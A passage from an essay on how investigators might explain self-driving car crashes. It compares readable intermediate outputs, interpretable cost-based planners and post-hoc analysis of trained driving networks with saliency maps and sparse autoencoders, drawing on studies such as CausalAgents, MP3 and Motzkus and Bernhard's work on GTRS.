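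A third factor that affects both the scene and the driver may cause such a correlation. Suppose half the training data comes from shopping streets and half from quiet roads. Shopping streets have parked cars 90% of the time, and drivers there slow down 80% of the time. Quiet roads have parked cars 10% of the time, and drivers there slow down 20% of the time. On both kinds of road, the parked cars themselves have no effect on whether drivers slow down.

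Across the whole data set, drivers slow down in 74% of scenes with parked cars and in 26% of scenes without them. A network that uses parked cars as its cue will imitate the drivers fairly well. To find the real effect of the cars, we have to put them in or take them out ourselves and average over the two kinds of road, which Guo and colleagues write as

P(Y | do(S)) = Σ_c P(Y | S, c) · P(c)

Here Y is slowing down, S is the presence of parked cars, c is the kind of road, and "do" marks an intervention. The probability of slowing down is 50% with or without parked cars. The network has learned a difference of 48 percentage points even though parked cars have no real effect, so it will make errors on a quiet road full of them.

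Tampuu and colleagues say that learning to drive by imitation is particularly prone to this, because sensor data contains so many accidental correlations. Joint training doesn't cause the problem, but it exposes the later stages to more of these correlations than a list of boxes would. *CausalVAD* (2026) argues that training a system's tasks together teaches it statistical rather than causal links between modules. *CausalVAD* is promoting its own remedy, but *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) also describes shortcut learning as an unsolved problem in end-to-end driving.

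### Removing road users who should not matter

One way to look for causal confusion is to delete something irrelevant from the input and check whether the output changes. *CausalAgents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), from Google and Waymo, applied this test to networks that only forecast. These networks received readable tracks and a map, so the test didn't cover any of the hidden interfaces described above.

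Five people watched each recorded scene and marked every road user who influenced how the recording car drove. The researchers counted a road user as relevant if at least one of the five marked it. On average, only 13% of road users were relevant. The researchers then deleted the others and had each network forecast the recording car's path again. They took the best of six forecasts and measured its average distance from the path the car really took.

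Deleting the irrelevant road users barely changed the average error of a network called MultiPath++, which rose from 0.376 to 0.395 metres. But the forecast improved in 43% of scenes, so large changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the error changed by an average of 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of its original size. The equivalent figures for the other networks ranged from 25% to 35%. In most scenes the error changed by no more than 10 centimetres, but in a few it changed by over a metre, and by as much as eight metres. In one of these, the network missed the right turn that the car was about to take.

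The researchers also varied what they deleted. Averaged across the networks, the error changed as follows:

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 m |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 m |
| As many irrelevant ones as there were relevant ones | 0.051 m |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 m |

The networks distinguished relevant from irrelevant road users, since deleting equal numbers of each had very different effects. But the irrelevant ones together mattered almost as much as the relevant ones. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned accidental patterns, such as the number of cars in a distant car park, or that nearly empty scenes may have been too rare in training. They also suggest that the networks may have used other vehicles to infer where the road was, even though they had a map, because some forecasts no longer followed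 the road layout once the vehicles were deleted.

Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) challenged the test in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*. The people marking the scenes did not have to consider chains of influence, so in a queue of five cars they would mark only the one directly in front. Also, removing one person may make no difference alone but matter once everybody else has been removed too. The researchers therefore simulated crowds of pedestrians, where they could delete one person, rerun the scene and measure the true effect. Forecasting networks trained on these crowds misjudged the effect of irrelevant people by only 2 to 5 centimetres. For people who did matter, the networks were wrong by 33 to 72 centimetres and mostly underestimated the effect, especially when it passed through somebody else.

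That comparison makes the networks look somewhat better at handling irrelevant people than they are, because an effect close to zero leaves less room for large errors. Simulated walkers are also much simpler than traffic. Still, the criticism weakens the 2022 result and shows that a network can also fail by giving too little weight to the person who started the chain of events.

Later tests on real traffic still find that forecasters are somewhat sensitive to irrelevant road users. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the deletions with two newer forecasters. Deleting irrelevant road users changed the error by 12.7% for one and 17.0% for the other, compared with 61.7% and 72.7% for deleting relevant ones. This looks like progress since 2022, although the networks and training data differ. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026)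 trained four forecasters without the most crowded 15% of scenes, then tested them on those scenes with the irrelevant road users deleted. Errors were 23% to 35% higher than in the less crowded scenes. Some of that increase comes from the scenes themselves, because a simple network that never sees other road users also did 6% worse on them.

More importantly for crash investigations, Jost and colleagues also estimated how much each road user helped or harmed a forecast, by adding road users in many different orders and averaging the change in accuracy. They did this for five copies of the same forecaster, trained on the same data from different random starting points. Repeating the estimate on the same copy gave consistent results. But the estimates of which road users helped differed between copies almost as much as random choices would. An explanation for one trained network may therefore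 be wrong for another trained on the same data, so an investigator needs the network that was in the car, not a retrained copy, even one that performs equally well.

Guo and colleagues at the carmaker Geely tested SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model that plans the car's path. They removed one detected object at a time from the model's internal features and measured how far the planned path moved. They used a separate formula to judge whether each object could physically matter, based on its type, how soon it might collide with the car and whether it was in the car's way. On average, removing an object that could matter moved the path 9.5 times as far as removing one that couldn't. In individual frames, however, removing the most influential irrelevant object moved it as far as removing a relevant one. A crash can depend on a few frames, so a good average is limited reassurance. Suppressing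 the irrelevant objects changed the standard test scores by less than 0.1 metres, which suggests that a developer who relied on those scores could miss the problem.

The formula can be wrong too. It could treat a parked van outside the car's path as unimportant, although a careful driver would slow down in case a child was behind it. It also uses the model's own detections, so it would be wrong about an object that the model had located incorrectly.

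### Obstacles that better records could remove

A crash can also be hard to explain because the log is incomplete, a problem that affects cascades as well. Joint training makes this more likely because the network's internal features take up so much space. UniAD's bird's-eye-view map alone contains about 10 million numbers. Recording it at two bytes per number and ten frames a second would take more than 700 gigabytes an hour. A company could save the sensor data instead and recompute the features later, but it would also need the contents of the track memory at the start of the recording.

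An investigation would also need the version of the software that the car was running when it crashed. Companies update their networks often, and a newer version may handle the same scene correctly without showing why the old one failed, as happened when Uber reran the Tempe crash.

Even the right network may not repeat its calculation exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time. The differences are usually tiny and harmless, but in the matching example above, changing the cyclist's score from 0.4001 to 0.3999 turns the pedestrian's correct track into a swapped one.

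Engineers can largely solve these problems by saving more data, archiving every version of the network and fixing the order of calculation, though this takes somewhat more storage and slows the system somewhat. They could then replay the crash and recover every number in the pedestrian's vector. They would still have to work out what those numbers represented and which of them had changed the forecast.

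## First view: readable intermediate outputs are enough

Investigators may not have to interpret the pedestrian's feature vector if the car also recorded her bounding box, track and forecast, and the score it gave each path it considered. They could compare these records with the sensor data and look for the earliest mistake. On the first view, this is enough to explain a crash, even if engineers trained all the stages together.

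The argument is that a box has a stable meaning because training penalises the network when the box misses the real object. It means the same thing in every scene and every version of the software, and anyone with a video of the crash can check it. By contrast, no label fixes what the 140th number in a feature vector represents, so its meaning can change whenever engineers retrain the network. Investigators explained most of what happened in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes from records of readable outputs such as boxes.

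### A cost for every place and moment

Boxes and forecasts describe other road users. To explain the car's own choice, investigators also need to know how it compared its options. In *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021) describe a network that outputs this comparison. They first presented the planner in 2019 and, like most of PnPNet's designers, worked at Uber and the University of Toronto.

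The network computes one set of features from a second of lidar data and a detailed road map, and two branches share those features. One branch returns a box for each vehicle, with its forecast positions over the next three seconds. The other returns a cost volume, which is a stack of grids, one for each half-second. Each 20-centimetre cell contains a number for how undesirable it would be for the car to be there at that moment.

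The planner then generates many paths that the car could physically follow, including straight lines, arcs and curves that tighten steadily, at various rates of braking and acceleration. It adds up the costs along each path and picks the one with the lowest total:

s* = argmin_s Σ_t c_t(s_t)

Here s_t is the car's position at time t on path s, and c_t is the grid for that time.

Suppose a van is about to pull out from the kerb ahead, and the planner compares three paths (using only three moments to keep the sums short):

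| Path | Cost at 1 s | Cost at 2 s | Cost at 3 s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Brake | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Move left | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 |

The car keeps its speed, and two seconds later it hits the van. The log shows that this path won by one point, and that the network gave a cost of only 3 to the place where the van would be. Any cost above 4 there would have made the car brake. The investigator knows which number was too low and by how much. If the log lists all the paths, the investigator can also check whether the planner considered a safer one, since it only samples paths and may have missed it.

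A cost is harder to check than a box because nobody can measure the correct cost of a patch of road. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained their model to give the path a human driver took a lower cost than randomly generated alternatives. The required margin increased with an alternative's distance from the human driver's path, and increased further if the alternative hit a vehicle or broke a traffic rule. As a result, a cost can only be interpreted relative to other costs in the same scene.

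In tests on recorded drives, the planner's path overlapped with another vehicle within three seconds in 0.78% of cases, compared with 1.72% for a similar network that only imitated human drivers and 2.21% for a planner with hand-set costs (0 for the road, 255 for detected vehicles and 100 for everywhere else). The last result is a problem for the first view, because the hand-set costs are much easier to explain than the learned ones but performed worse. However, three fixed values are crude, and a more careful set might have done better.

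Zeng and colleagues also trained versions with and without the boxes. When neither version had the extra margin for collisions and broken rules, the rates were 1.40% with boxes and 1.42% without. In this system, at least, producing the boxes hardly affected how safely the car planned.

The design has a weakness for investigators because the branch that computes the costs never receives the boxes. The network could correctly forecast that the van will pull out and still give its future position a cost of 3. Whether planners use the outputs they display is a separate dispute, but some later designs avoid the problem by calculating the costs from those outputs.

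### Predicting occupied space

*Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) describes one such design. The network predicts occupancy, the probability that something will occupy each patch of ground at each moment, and the planner penalizes possible paths according to these probabilities.

Casas, Sadat and Urtasun (2021), in *MP3*, developed the idea further and gave a safety reason for replacing the list of objects. To produce its list, a detector usually discards everything below some confidence score, which may include a real person. An occupancy map keeps the low probability that someone is there, so the planner can still take it into account.

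MP3 predicts which cells are occupied now, with separate grids for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. It also predicts a motion field, which gives several possible velocities for whatever is in each cell and a probability for each. From these it calculates future occupancy:

p(flow from i to j) = p(i is occupied) · p(whatever is in i moves to j)

p(j is occupied next) = 1 − Π_i (1 − p(flow from i to j))

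Suppose the parked van half hides our pedestrian, and MP3 gives her cell a 0.4 probability of containing a pedestrian. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 would list nobody. The motion field gives a 0.7 probability that anyone there will step into a certain road cell, so the flow into that cell is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. A neighbouring cell has an occupancy of 0.2 and a 0.5 probability of movement into the same road cell, which adds a flow of 0.1. The probability that the road cell will be occupied is 1 − 0.72 × 0.9, or about 35%.

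MP3 sets the collision cost at each point on a possible path to the highest such probability under the car's outline. If the car drove on and hit her, an investigator could trace the 35% back to the two cells it came from. Casas and colleagues point out that this was impossible with the 2020 design, which predicted future occupancy without recording where it came from.

MP3 adds other penalties, such as those for leaving the road, straying from the lane, following too closely and braking harshly. The total is a weighted sum, so an investigator with the predicted maps could redo the rest of the planner's calculation by hand. Casas and colleagues first trained the network that predicts the map, the occupancy and the route. They then froze it and trained only the weights in the sum, because they found this more stable than training everything at once.

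MP3 was also safer in simulation than the planner of Zeng and colleagues. Casas and colleagues tested both in 164 difficult scenes in which other vehicles could react to the car. MP3 drove an average of 1,037 metres per collision, compared with 332 for Zeng and colleagues' planner and 159 for a version of that planner that received the same navigation commands as MP3. Casas and colleagues were testing their own system, but the results are still evidence that a planner can be both easier to inspect and safer.

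Occupancy maps also don't identify individual road users, so a log may show that a pedestrian was probably in a certain cell without showing that the car had been tracking the same person for the past three seconds. *Occupancy Flow Fields for Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving* (2022) adds that MP3 cannot represent "speculative agents", meaning road users the car has not yet seen, and describes a model that can. In the Santa Monica case, an output like this could have shown whether the Waymo had allowed for a child hidden behind the queue of cars.

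### When the readable output is poor or comes too early

MP3 and its predecessors rely on lidar. In *ST-P3*, Hu, Chen and colleagues built a similar system that uses only cameras. It predicts overhead maps of the drivable area, lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. It then scores possible paths using both hand-designed costs based on these maps and a learned cost volume, which they limit so that it cannot dominate.

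However, ST-P3 adjusts the lowest-cost path before driving it. Another recurrent network makes this adjustment using features from the front camera, mainly so that the car reacts to traffic lights. From a log of both paths, an investigator could see how far the adjustment moved the car but not why. The adjustment reduced the collision rate in the designers' tests from 0.85% to 0.51%, so some of the system's safety comes from a step that an investigator can't read.

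The maps were often inaccurate. The overlap between predicted and true areas was 40.1% of their combined area for vehicles, but only 14.5% for pedestrians. Pedestrians are small, so an error of one cell lowers this score a lot, and two earlier models scored only about 17%. Even so, an investigator would learn little from finding that the pedestrian map was wrong just before a crash, because it was probably also wrong many times when no crash followed. To blame an output for a crash, the investigator has to show that a correct output would have changed what the car did.

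### A vehicle that was not there

*Rethinking Self-Driving* (Li, Motoyoshi and colleagues, 2018), a small study from Waseda University, used readable outputs to diagnose a driving failure. The researchers wanted a network that could help explain accidents. They first trained its perception module, using camera images from a driving simulator, to label every pixel by what it showed (road, car and so on) and to estimate how far away it was. They then froze this module and trained a driving module on its features.

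In one test, the car only had to drive straight ahead, in a town and weather it had not seen in training. The car failed to start at sunset in light rain. The researchers looked at the two perception maps and saw a car marked directly in front, although the road was empty. They concluded that the driving module had stopped for this phantom car. They attributed the phantom to sunlight reflected from the wet road, which they say sometimes fools people looking at the same image.

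On the first view, readable intermediate outputs make this kind of explanation possible. The perception maps let the researchers trace the failure to perception rather than to the driving module, which had responded sensibly to a car shown in its way. If a single network without these maps had driven the car, the researchers would have seen only that it did not move.

This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a single failure and the researchers diagnosed it by looking at maps that the driving module did not receive. That module received only features from an earlier layer of the perception module. The self-driving car probably did stop because of the phantom car, but to confirm that, someone would have to remove the phantom from the features and see whether the self-driving car set off.

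The study also bears on whether engineers should train the stages together. On the hardest task, navigating through traffic in a new town and new weather, the original system succeeded 62% of the time. When Li and colleagues let the driving data change the perception module too, success fell to 33%. They suggest that the further training destroyed some of what the module had learned about perception. When they skipped the perception training, success was only 16%. Training the stages separately improved performance in this study, though a small network in a 2018 simulator can't settle the matter for modern systems.

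### Keeping the stages separately trained

Some engineers therefore go further and argue for training the stages separately, with only readable tracks passing between them. The forecaster then never receives the hidden features that made PnPNet and UniAD hard to investigate. An investigator can also correct the pedestrian's position in the track, rerun the forecaster and check whether the forecast improves.

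Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, mainly at the research laboratory of the French car-parts maker Valeo, tested this approach in a public competition (*Valeo4Cast*, 2024). They trained a detector, a tracker and a forecaster separately, then trained the forecaster further on the imperfect tracks that the first two produced.

The competition used Argoverse 2, a set of 1,000 short recordings with 26 kinds of object. Systems had to forecast from sensor data where each object would be three seconds later. The main score, forecasting mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and counts an object as correct only if the system gets both its present and final positions right. It gives separate weight to objects that stand still and objects that move in different ways, so a system can't do well just by recognising parked cars.

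| System | Year | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le3DE2E | 2023 | Joint | 46.70 |
| Le3DE2E | 2024 | Joint | 50.53 |
| Valeo4Cast | 2024 | Separate | 63.82 |

Le3DE2E came from Lenovo and several Chinese universities. *Technical Report for Argoverse Challenges on Unified Sensor-based Detection, Tracking, and Forecasting* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the first version as a network modelled on UniAD, with lidar added. That version won the Argoverse challenge in 2023. In 2024, Le3DE2E detected and tracked objects better than Valeo4Cast but trailed it by more than 13 points on forecasting.

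The result shows that separate stages can beat a joint network, but not that separation was the reason. The two teams used different components, and Le3DE2E was only partly joint, because Wang and colleagues froze the networks that process the raw images and lidar while they trained the rest together. Most of Valeo4Cast's advantage also seems to come from its final round of training, which raised its score on the validation recordings from 43.3 to 63.0.

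That last step also lets errors cancel out again, because the forecaster can learn to correct for the detector's usual mistakes. If an investigator then replaced the detector's position with the correct one, the forecast would get worse, and the detector might seem blameless. But Xu and colleagues let the forecaster adapt to the detector without letting forecasting errors change how the detector represents road users, so any mistakes the forecaster has learned to correct for must still be visible in the tracks.

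### Whether separate stages now cost performance

Critics of separate stages make two technical objections. *DeTra*, which describes a joint model for detection and forecasting, argues that the "very thin interface" between separate stages loses information and that their errors compound. The self-driving company Waabi, presenting the same model, adds that a detector trained on its own gets no training signal about which of its mistakes will harm the forecast, and gives an incorrect heading as an example. Suppose the detector gets a car's heading wrong by 10 degrees. The box still overlaps the car well, so the detection loss barely increases. But if the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and the forecaster extends its path along that heading, the forecast will be about 5 metres off after three seconds.

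Recent research mostly favours joint models. *ForeSight* (Papais, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines detection and forecasting from cameras without a tracker. On nuScenes it scored 54.9%, a reported 9.3% improvement over earlier methods, on a measure that rewards objects both found and forecast correctly and penalises false alarms. MASAR, another joint model, also has low forecast error, and Bencheikh Lehocine and colleagues raise the same objections to box interfaces as *DeTra*. *MC-DeTra* (September 2026) builds on DeTra because, according to the paper, DeTra is the strongest joint model of its kind that uses lidar.

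ForeSight also shows how a joint model can make the earliest mistake harder to find. It feeds its forecasts back into a memory that the detector uses for the next frame. A wrong box may therefore come from a wrong forecast a moment before, which may come from an earlier wrong box, so an investigator would have to trace the error back through many frames.

*Li-ViP3D++* (2026) proposes a joint model, but it accepts that many of the arguments for separate modules are well supported. It lists clearer attribution of errors among the advantages that advocates of separate modules claim. But it says that nobody has yet shown a practical way to stop errors from accumulating between modules in a system that runs fast enough for a car. Valeo4Cast's extra training reduces the harm these errors do, but Valeo4Cast was a competition entry and did not have to run in real time.

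Having a network produce readable outputs seems to harm its performance little or not at all. Zeng and colleagues found no loss of safety from adding boxes, and Waymo says that its jointly trained model outputs explicit objects. Performance may suffer, however, if the stages exchange nothing else. The strongest results of 2025 and 2026 reported here come from joint models, but they can't be compared directly with Valeo4Cast's because the sensors, recordings and scores differ. A fair test would train the same components on the same data twice, once separately and once together.

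### From the wrong output to its cause

With good records, investigators can often say which output was wrong, but they may have trouble if several were slightly wrong. Suppose a car using MP3 drove on and hit the half-hidden pedestrian. The probability that she was there, the probability that she would step out, and the weight on the collision cost might all have been slightly too low, with each error small enough to pass as normal. Correcting any one of them might have made the car brake, so investigators would have no single stage to blame.

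Even when one output is plainly wrong, investigators can't tell from the record why the stage produced it. In Tempe, an engineer had written the rule that discarded the pedestrian's history, so investigators could read it. The Waseda researchers had no such rule. They found a phantom car in the perception maps and a bright reflection in the image, and reasonably connected the two, but the network might have responded to the colour of the sunset, or to a dark patch of road that resembled the shadow under a car.

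The difference affects how engineers would fix the system. If the reflection caused the failure, they could add pictures of wet roads to the training data, but if the sunset caused it, they would also need pictures of dry roads at dusk. The perception maps would look the same in both cases.

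## Second view: analyse the trained network

The Waseda researchers could not tell whether the reflection or the sunset had produced their phantom car. The second view is that engineers should look for the answer in the network's internal features. They analyse the driving network after training, without changing it, so the explanation is post hoc.

The main argument for this approach is that it examines the network that was in the car. Engineers who redesign a network to make it easier to explain get a different network, and even copies trained on the same data can base their decisions on different road users. Analysis after training also leaves the car's driving unchanged and works on cars already on the road. It might find a cause that nobody thought to label, whereas a log contains only the outputs that engineers chose to save.

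### Maps of where the network looked

A saliency map highlights the pixels in the camera image that most influence an output. In the simplest kind, a pixel appears bright if making it slightly brighter in the image would change the score for braking a lot. One backward pass through the network gives this rate of change for every pixel.

Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score among the units that produced it. It works backwards one layer at a time, using

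R_i = (z_i·w_i / Σ_j z_j·w_j) · R_out

Here z_i is the activity of unit i, w_i is the weight on its connection to the next layer, and R_out is the relevance to divide. If two units contribute 3 and 1, and R_out is 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer back to the image gives each pixel a share of the relevance.

Attention maps use the weights that the network computes anyway when it compares a query q with a vector k_i for each patch of the image. The weight of patch i is

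a_i = exp(q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j)

If three patches match the query with strengths of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. Some networks calculate the weights differently. *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that summarises the features at each location, turns the summary into a weight between 0 and 1, and multiplies the features by that weight.

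Both kinds of map show which parts of the scene the network focused on, but not what it inferred from them. If the map is bright over our pedestrian at the kerb, the network may have predicted that she would step out or that she would wait. Kirby and colleagues show a car crossing a junction with traffic lights while its scoring module attends mainly to the rear camera. They suggest that training the module to score traffic-light compliance might help, but the map can't show what information the module was using from the rear view.

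*Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) changes the training to try to make such maps more useful, so its method is not purely post hoc. It adds a loss that rewards a network's internal feature maps for responding to different parts of the image. It then uses EigenCAM to display the dominant pattern in the image features as a heatmap. EigenCAM doesn't use the steering command, so it can't show which features the command depended on.

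In one simulated town, the heatmap's coverage of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights rose from 9% to 30% of their area, and its coverage of pedestrians alone rose from 7% to 60%. But only about 2% of the highlighted area was on these objects, both before and after the change. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn point out that the objects are small and that the network also needs other parts of the scene. An investigator would still have to work out why the network had highlighted the other 98% or so.

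The car's average score on a set of simulated routes rose from 53 to 62 out of 100, and it ran fewer red lights. But the heatmaps correlated only weakly with steering, at 0.12 and 0.19 for the network's two steering outputs. The car also missed more stop signs. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute this to its higher speed and to stop markings painted on the road, which come into view late. They inferred this from the car's behaviour and the road layout, not from the heatmaps.

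### Splitting a feature vector into components

A sparse autoencoder is meant to show what the network represents. It is a small network that rewrites a feature vector x as a combination of a few components:

x ≈ Dz

Each column of the table D is one component, and z lists how much of each is present. Most entries in z are zero.

For the earlier toy network with two numbers, an ideal autoencoder would have the columns (1, 0) for leaning forward, (0, 1) for being a child and (−1, −1) for waiting at a bus stop. A leaning adult at a bus stop has the vector (0, −1), which the autoencoder would rewrite as the sum of the leaning and bus stop columns, or z = (1, 0, 1). An investigator could then remove the leaning entry without changing the bus stop entry.

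Nobody supplies these columns. An encoder E proposes z for each vector, and training adjusts E and D to reduce the reconstruction loss over many recorded scenes:

‖x − D·E(x)‖²

A common way to keep z sparse is to keep only its k largest entries and set the rest to zero. Without such a limit, the autoencoder could use a little of every component each time, and none would need a clear meaning. But too strict a limit loses information. With k = 1, the best description of the leaning adult is the bus-stop component at half strength, which omits the lean. The autoencoder also cannot recover anything the network has already lost, such as the leaning child at a bus stop, whose vector is (0, 0).

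In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) applied the method to networks that forecast from readable tracks. They found a direction that represented speed by comparing the feature vectors of slow and fast road users, and refined it with a sparse autoencoder. Adding or subtracting this direction changed the forecast speed almost in proportion, over a range from half to one and a half times the original. Because this was an intervention, it is good evidence that the forecasts depended on that direction.

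However, the direction for speed was only 7.8 degrees away from the direction from pedestrians to vehicles. Taş and Wagner expected an overlap because vehicles move faster. But if our pedestrian's vector had too large a component in this direction, an investigator might not be able to tell whether the network predicted that she would run or partly mistook her for a car.

### From components to driving scores

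*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, July 2026) went further and linked components to a car's choice of path. It studied two driving models, GTRS and iPad, which both score many possible paths for the car and pick the best.

*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025) introduced GTRS, and a combination of six GTRS models won a driving challenge. *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that starts with a set of proposed paths and repeatedly refines them using features from several cameras. GTRS is easier to analyse because it predicts a separate score for each aspect of driving, such as avoiding collisions or obeying traffic lights, while iPad focuses on one overall score.

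Just before scoring, each model has one feature vector for every possible path. Motzkus and Bernhard froze the driving model and inserted the autoencoder there, so the scoring module received the reconstruction Dz instead of x. They chose this point because the vector should contain all the model's information about the scene, and the scores depend directly on it. For GTRS they settled on an autoencoder with 256 components, at most 64 of them active at once.

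They named components in several ways:

- They looked up the recorded scenes in which a component was most active and checked what those scenes had in common.
- They grouped components that tended to be active together. One group responded to junctions and lane markings, another to following other vehicles, and another to straight roads.
- They traced the relevance of the chosen path's score back through a single component to the camera image.
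- They removed an input, such as one camera or the car's speed, and checked which components changed.

In one scene, GTRS selected a path straight ahead. Component 162, which responds to yellow markings at left turns, was highly active, suggesting that GTRS had detected the markings. The component's relevance was negative, so the markings lowered the selected path's score. A saliency map of the whole network would not separate the detection of the markings from their effect on the score.

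Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the maps for single components can also be misleading. A component may represent lighting or weather, which has no particular place in the image. The design of GTRS's image layers also tends to produce strong relevance at the centre of the image, which may hide the real signal. Such a map would therefore be a poor way to find out whether the sunset caused the Waseda phantom.

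To link components to scores, they first made a quick estimate of how much component i affected score h:

effect ≈ (∂f_h/∂z_i) · (z_i − average z_i)

Suppose a component's value is 2.0 in a scene and 0.5 on average, and the collision score, which is high when the path is safe, falls by 0.1 for each unit the component increases. We would then estimate that the component's unusual value lowered the score by about 0.15. For the components with the largest estimates, Motzkus and Bernhard then set the value to its average and recalculated the scores. If the collision score rose from 0.80 to 0.93, the measured effect would be 0.13. They kept only the links that were strong compared with the strongest link to the same score.

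### The car ahead and the unused camera

One group of components responded to a vehicle ahead. In Motzkus and Bernhard's analysis, these components affected the collision scores much more for paths that would probably hit that vehicle than for safe paths, as they should in a sensible driving model.

But the same components also affected every other score. Component 58 influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, although a car ahead doesn't change what the lights require. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the training data, where a vehicle close in front often means the self-driving car is approaching a junction or traffic light.

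This is a specific, testable example of causal confusion. If the car ran a red light on an empty road, an investigator could check whether component 58 was unusually low and whether raising it would have changed the chosen path. But the influence alone doesn't prove that GTRS handles traffic lights badly. Human drivers also take a queue of stopped cars as a sign of a red light, and the model may use the lights as well.

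In iPad, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the components, and Motzkus and Bernhard found that the camera had no measurable influence on the output. This could matter a great deal after a crash in which the car pulled out in front of a faster vehicle. An investigator can run this test without naming the components, by removing the rear image and comparing the planned paths. Kirby and colleagues' model paid attention to the rear camera, and the same test would show whether that camera affected its plan.

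Motzkus and Bernhard think other models trained on the same data may ignore the rear camera too. One possible reason is that the scoring rules penalise only collisions that are the car's fault, and the car is often not at fault when it is hit from behind.

### Switching off three components

Motzkus and Bernhard measured driving performance with NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from recorded drives. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes how it simulates the car following a four-second plan while the recorded traffic replays around it. The second version of the benchmark calculates the score for a scene as follows, according to *SimWAM* (2026):

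NC · DAC · DDC · TLC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

The first four terms measure whether the car avoids at-fault collisions, stays in the drivable area, drives in the right direction and obeys traffic lights. If any of them is zero, the whole score is zero. The terms in brackets cover progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort.

Inserting the autoencoder lowered GTRS's score from 0.524 to about 0.497, even though the autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the feature vectors. The missing 0.5% can matter because the model picks one path from many, and a tiny error can reverse the order of two paths with nearly equal scores.

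Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three components, numbers 177, 59 and 71, by setting them to zero in every scene. Component 177 had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two were closely correlated with it. The overall score rose to 0.593, well above that of the original model. Several of its parts changed as well:

| Average score | Autoencoder only | Three components off |
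|---|---|---|
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The car drove more cautiously, which the formula rewards even though the car makes less progress. In a scene where everything else is perfect, reducing progress from 0.638 to 0.538 lowers the score by only about 0.03 points, whereas leaving the road can reduce it to zero. A passenger or a driver stuck behind the car might give progress more weight.

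Some of the gain may also have come from something other than removing a fault. Motzkus and Bernhard do not mention choosing the components on one set of recordings and testing them on another. If they used the same scenes for both, they may have picked components that happened to raise the score on those scenes when switched off. Using different scenes might not be enough, because NAVSIM contains several scenes from the same drive. They also do not report the effect of switching off three other components, or of making GTRS drive more slowly.

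The rejected autoencoders that reproduced at least 98% of the variance had overall scores from 0.418 to 0.552 with every component left on. The best had 1,024 components and beat the original model, although nobody had switched off a component to fix a fault. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that an engineer has found out what was wrong.

A bigger problem for the second view is that Motzkus and Bernhard never say what components 177, 59 and 71 represent. They may have improved the car's driving, but have not explained why it drove badly before.

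### What an investigator could learn about one crash

Suppose a car with a model like GTRS drove straight on and hit our pedestrian, and the company saved the sensor data and the exact version of the network. An investigator could insert an autoencoder into the network and rerun the last few seconds. If the model now braked, the autoencoder would have lost information that affected the original decision, so the autoencoder's components couldn't be trusted to explain it.

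If the model still drove on, the investigator could change one component at a time to see which changes would have made it brake. If the most important component usually responded to a vehicle ahead, the investigator might suspect that the car had treated the road as clear because another car had just driven through. Engineers could then check whether the model made the same mistake in similar recordings. But if the component was known only as number 177, the investigator would know which component had changed the decision but not what in the street it represented.

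A component's name may be wrong even when it seems obvious. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), using a planner with a single front camera. They edited images to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and noted which components changed. They then increased those components directly and measured whether the car braked more or less. The result matched the response to the edited images in only 61% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.17. Some of the edited images were unrealistic, which may have weakened the result, but a component that responds to red lights evidently need not make the car brake.

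Some components did have dependable effects. Increasing one of them led to more braking in all 64 scenes where Gagvani and colleagues tested it. They also found four groups of components that corresponded to turning left, turning right, driving straight slowly and driving straight fast. From these groups alone, they could identify the instruction to turn or go straight with 98.3% accuracy. This result is less impressive because the planner receives the instruction as an input. The instruction and the car's own recent movement together accounted for 67% of the variation in the components. The image accounted for the rest, partly through its interaction with the other two.

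Rare events are likely to be the hardest to name. In the same study, 125 of the 384 components were active in fewer than 0.5% of scenes, and Gagvani and colleagues left them out of the grouping because they had too few examples to compare. A crash may well depend on something that rarely appears in the network's data, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

The cause may also be a component that should have been active and wasn't. An investigator could raise a component for pedestrians to its usual level and find that the car would have braked. But in GTRS and iPad the autoencoder comes just before the scoring module, so whatever kept the component low happened earlier in the network. Investigators could also train autoencoders for earlier layers, as Gagvani and colleagues did for each of their planner's four main processing blocks. Each autoencoder would add another set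 of components to name. None of these studies put an autoencoder inside a learned tracker such as PnPNet's, where the mistake might have begun a second before the crash.

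## Third view: train the tracker to follow a stated causal procedure

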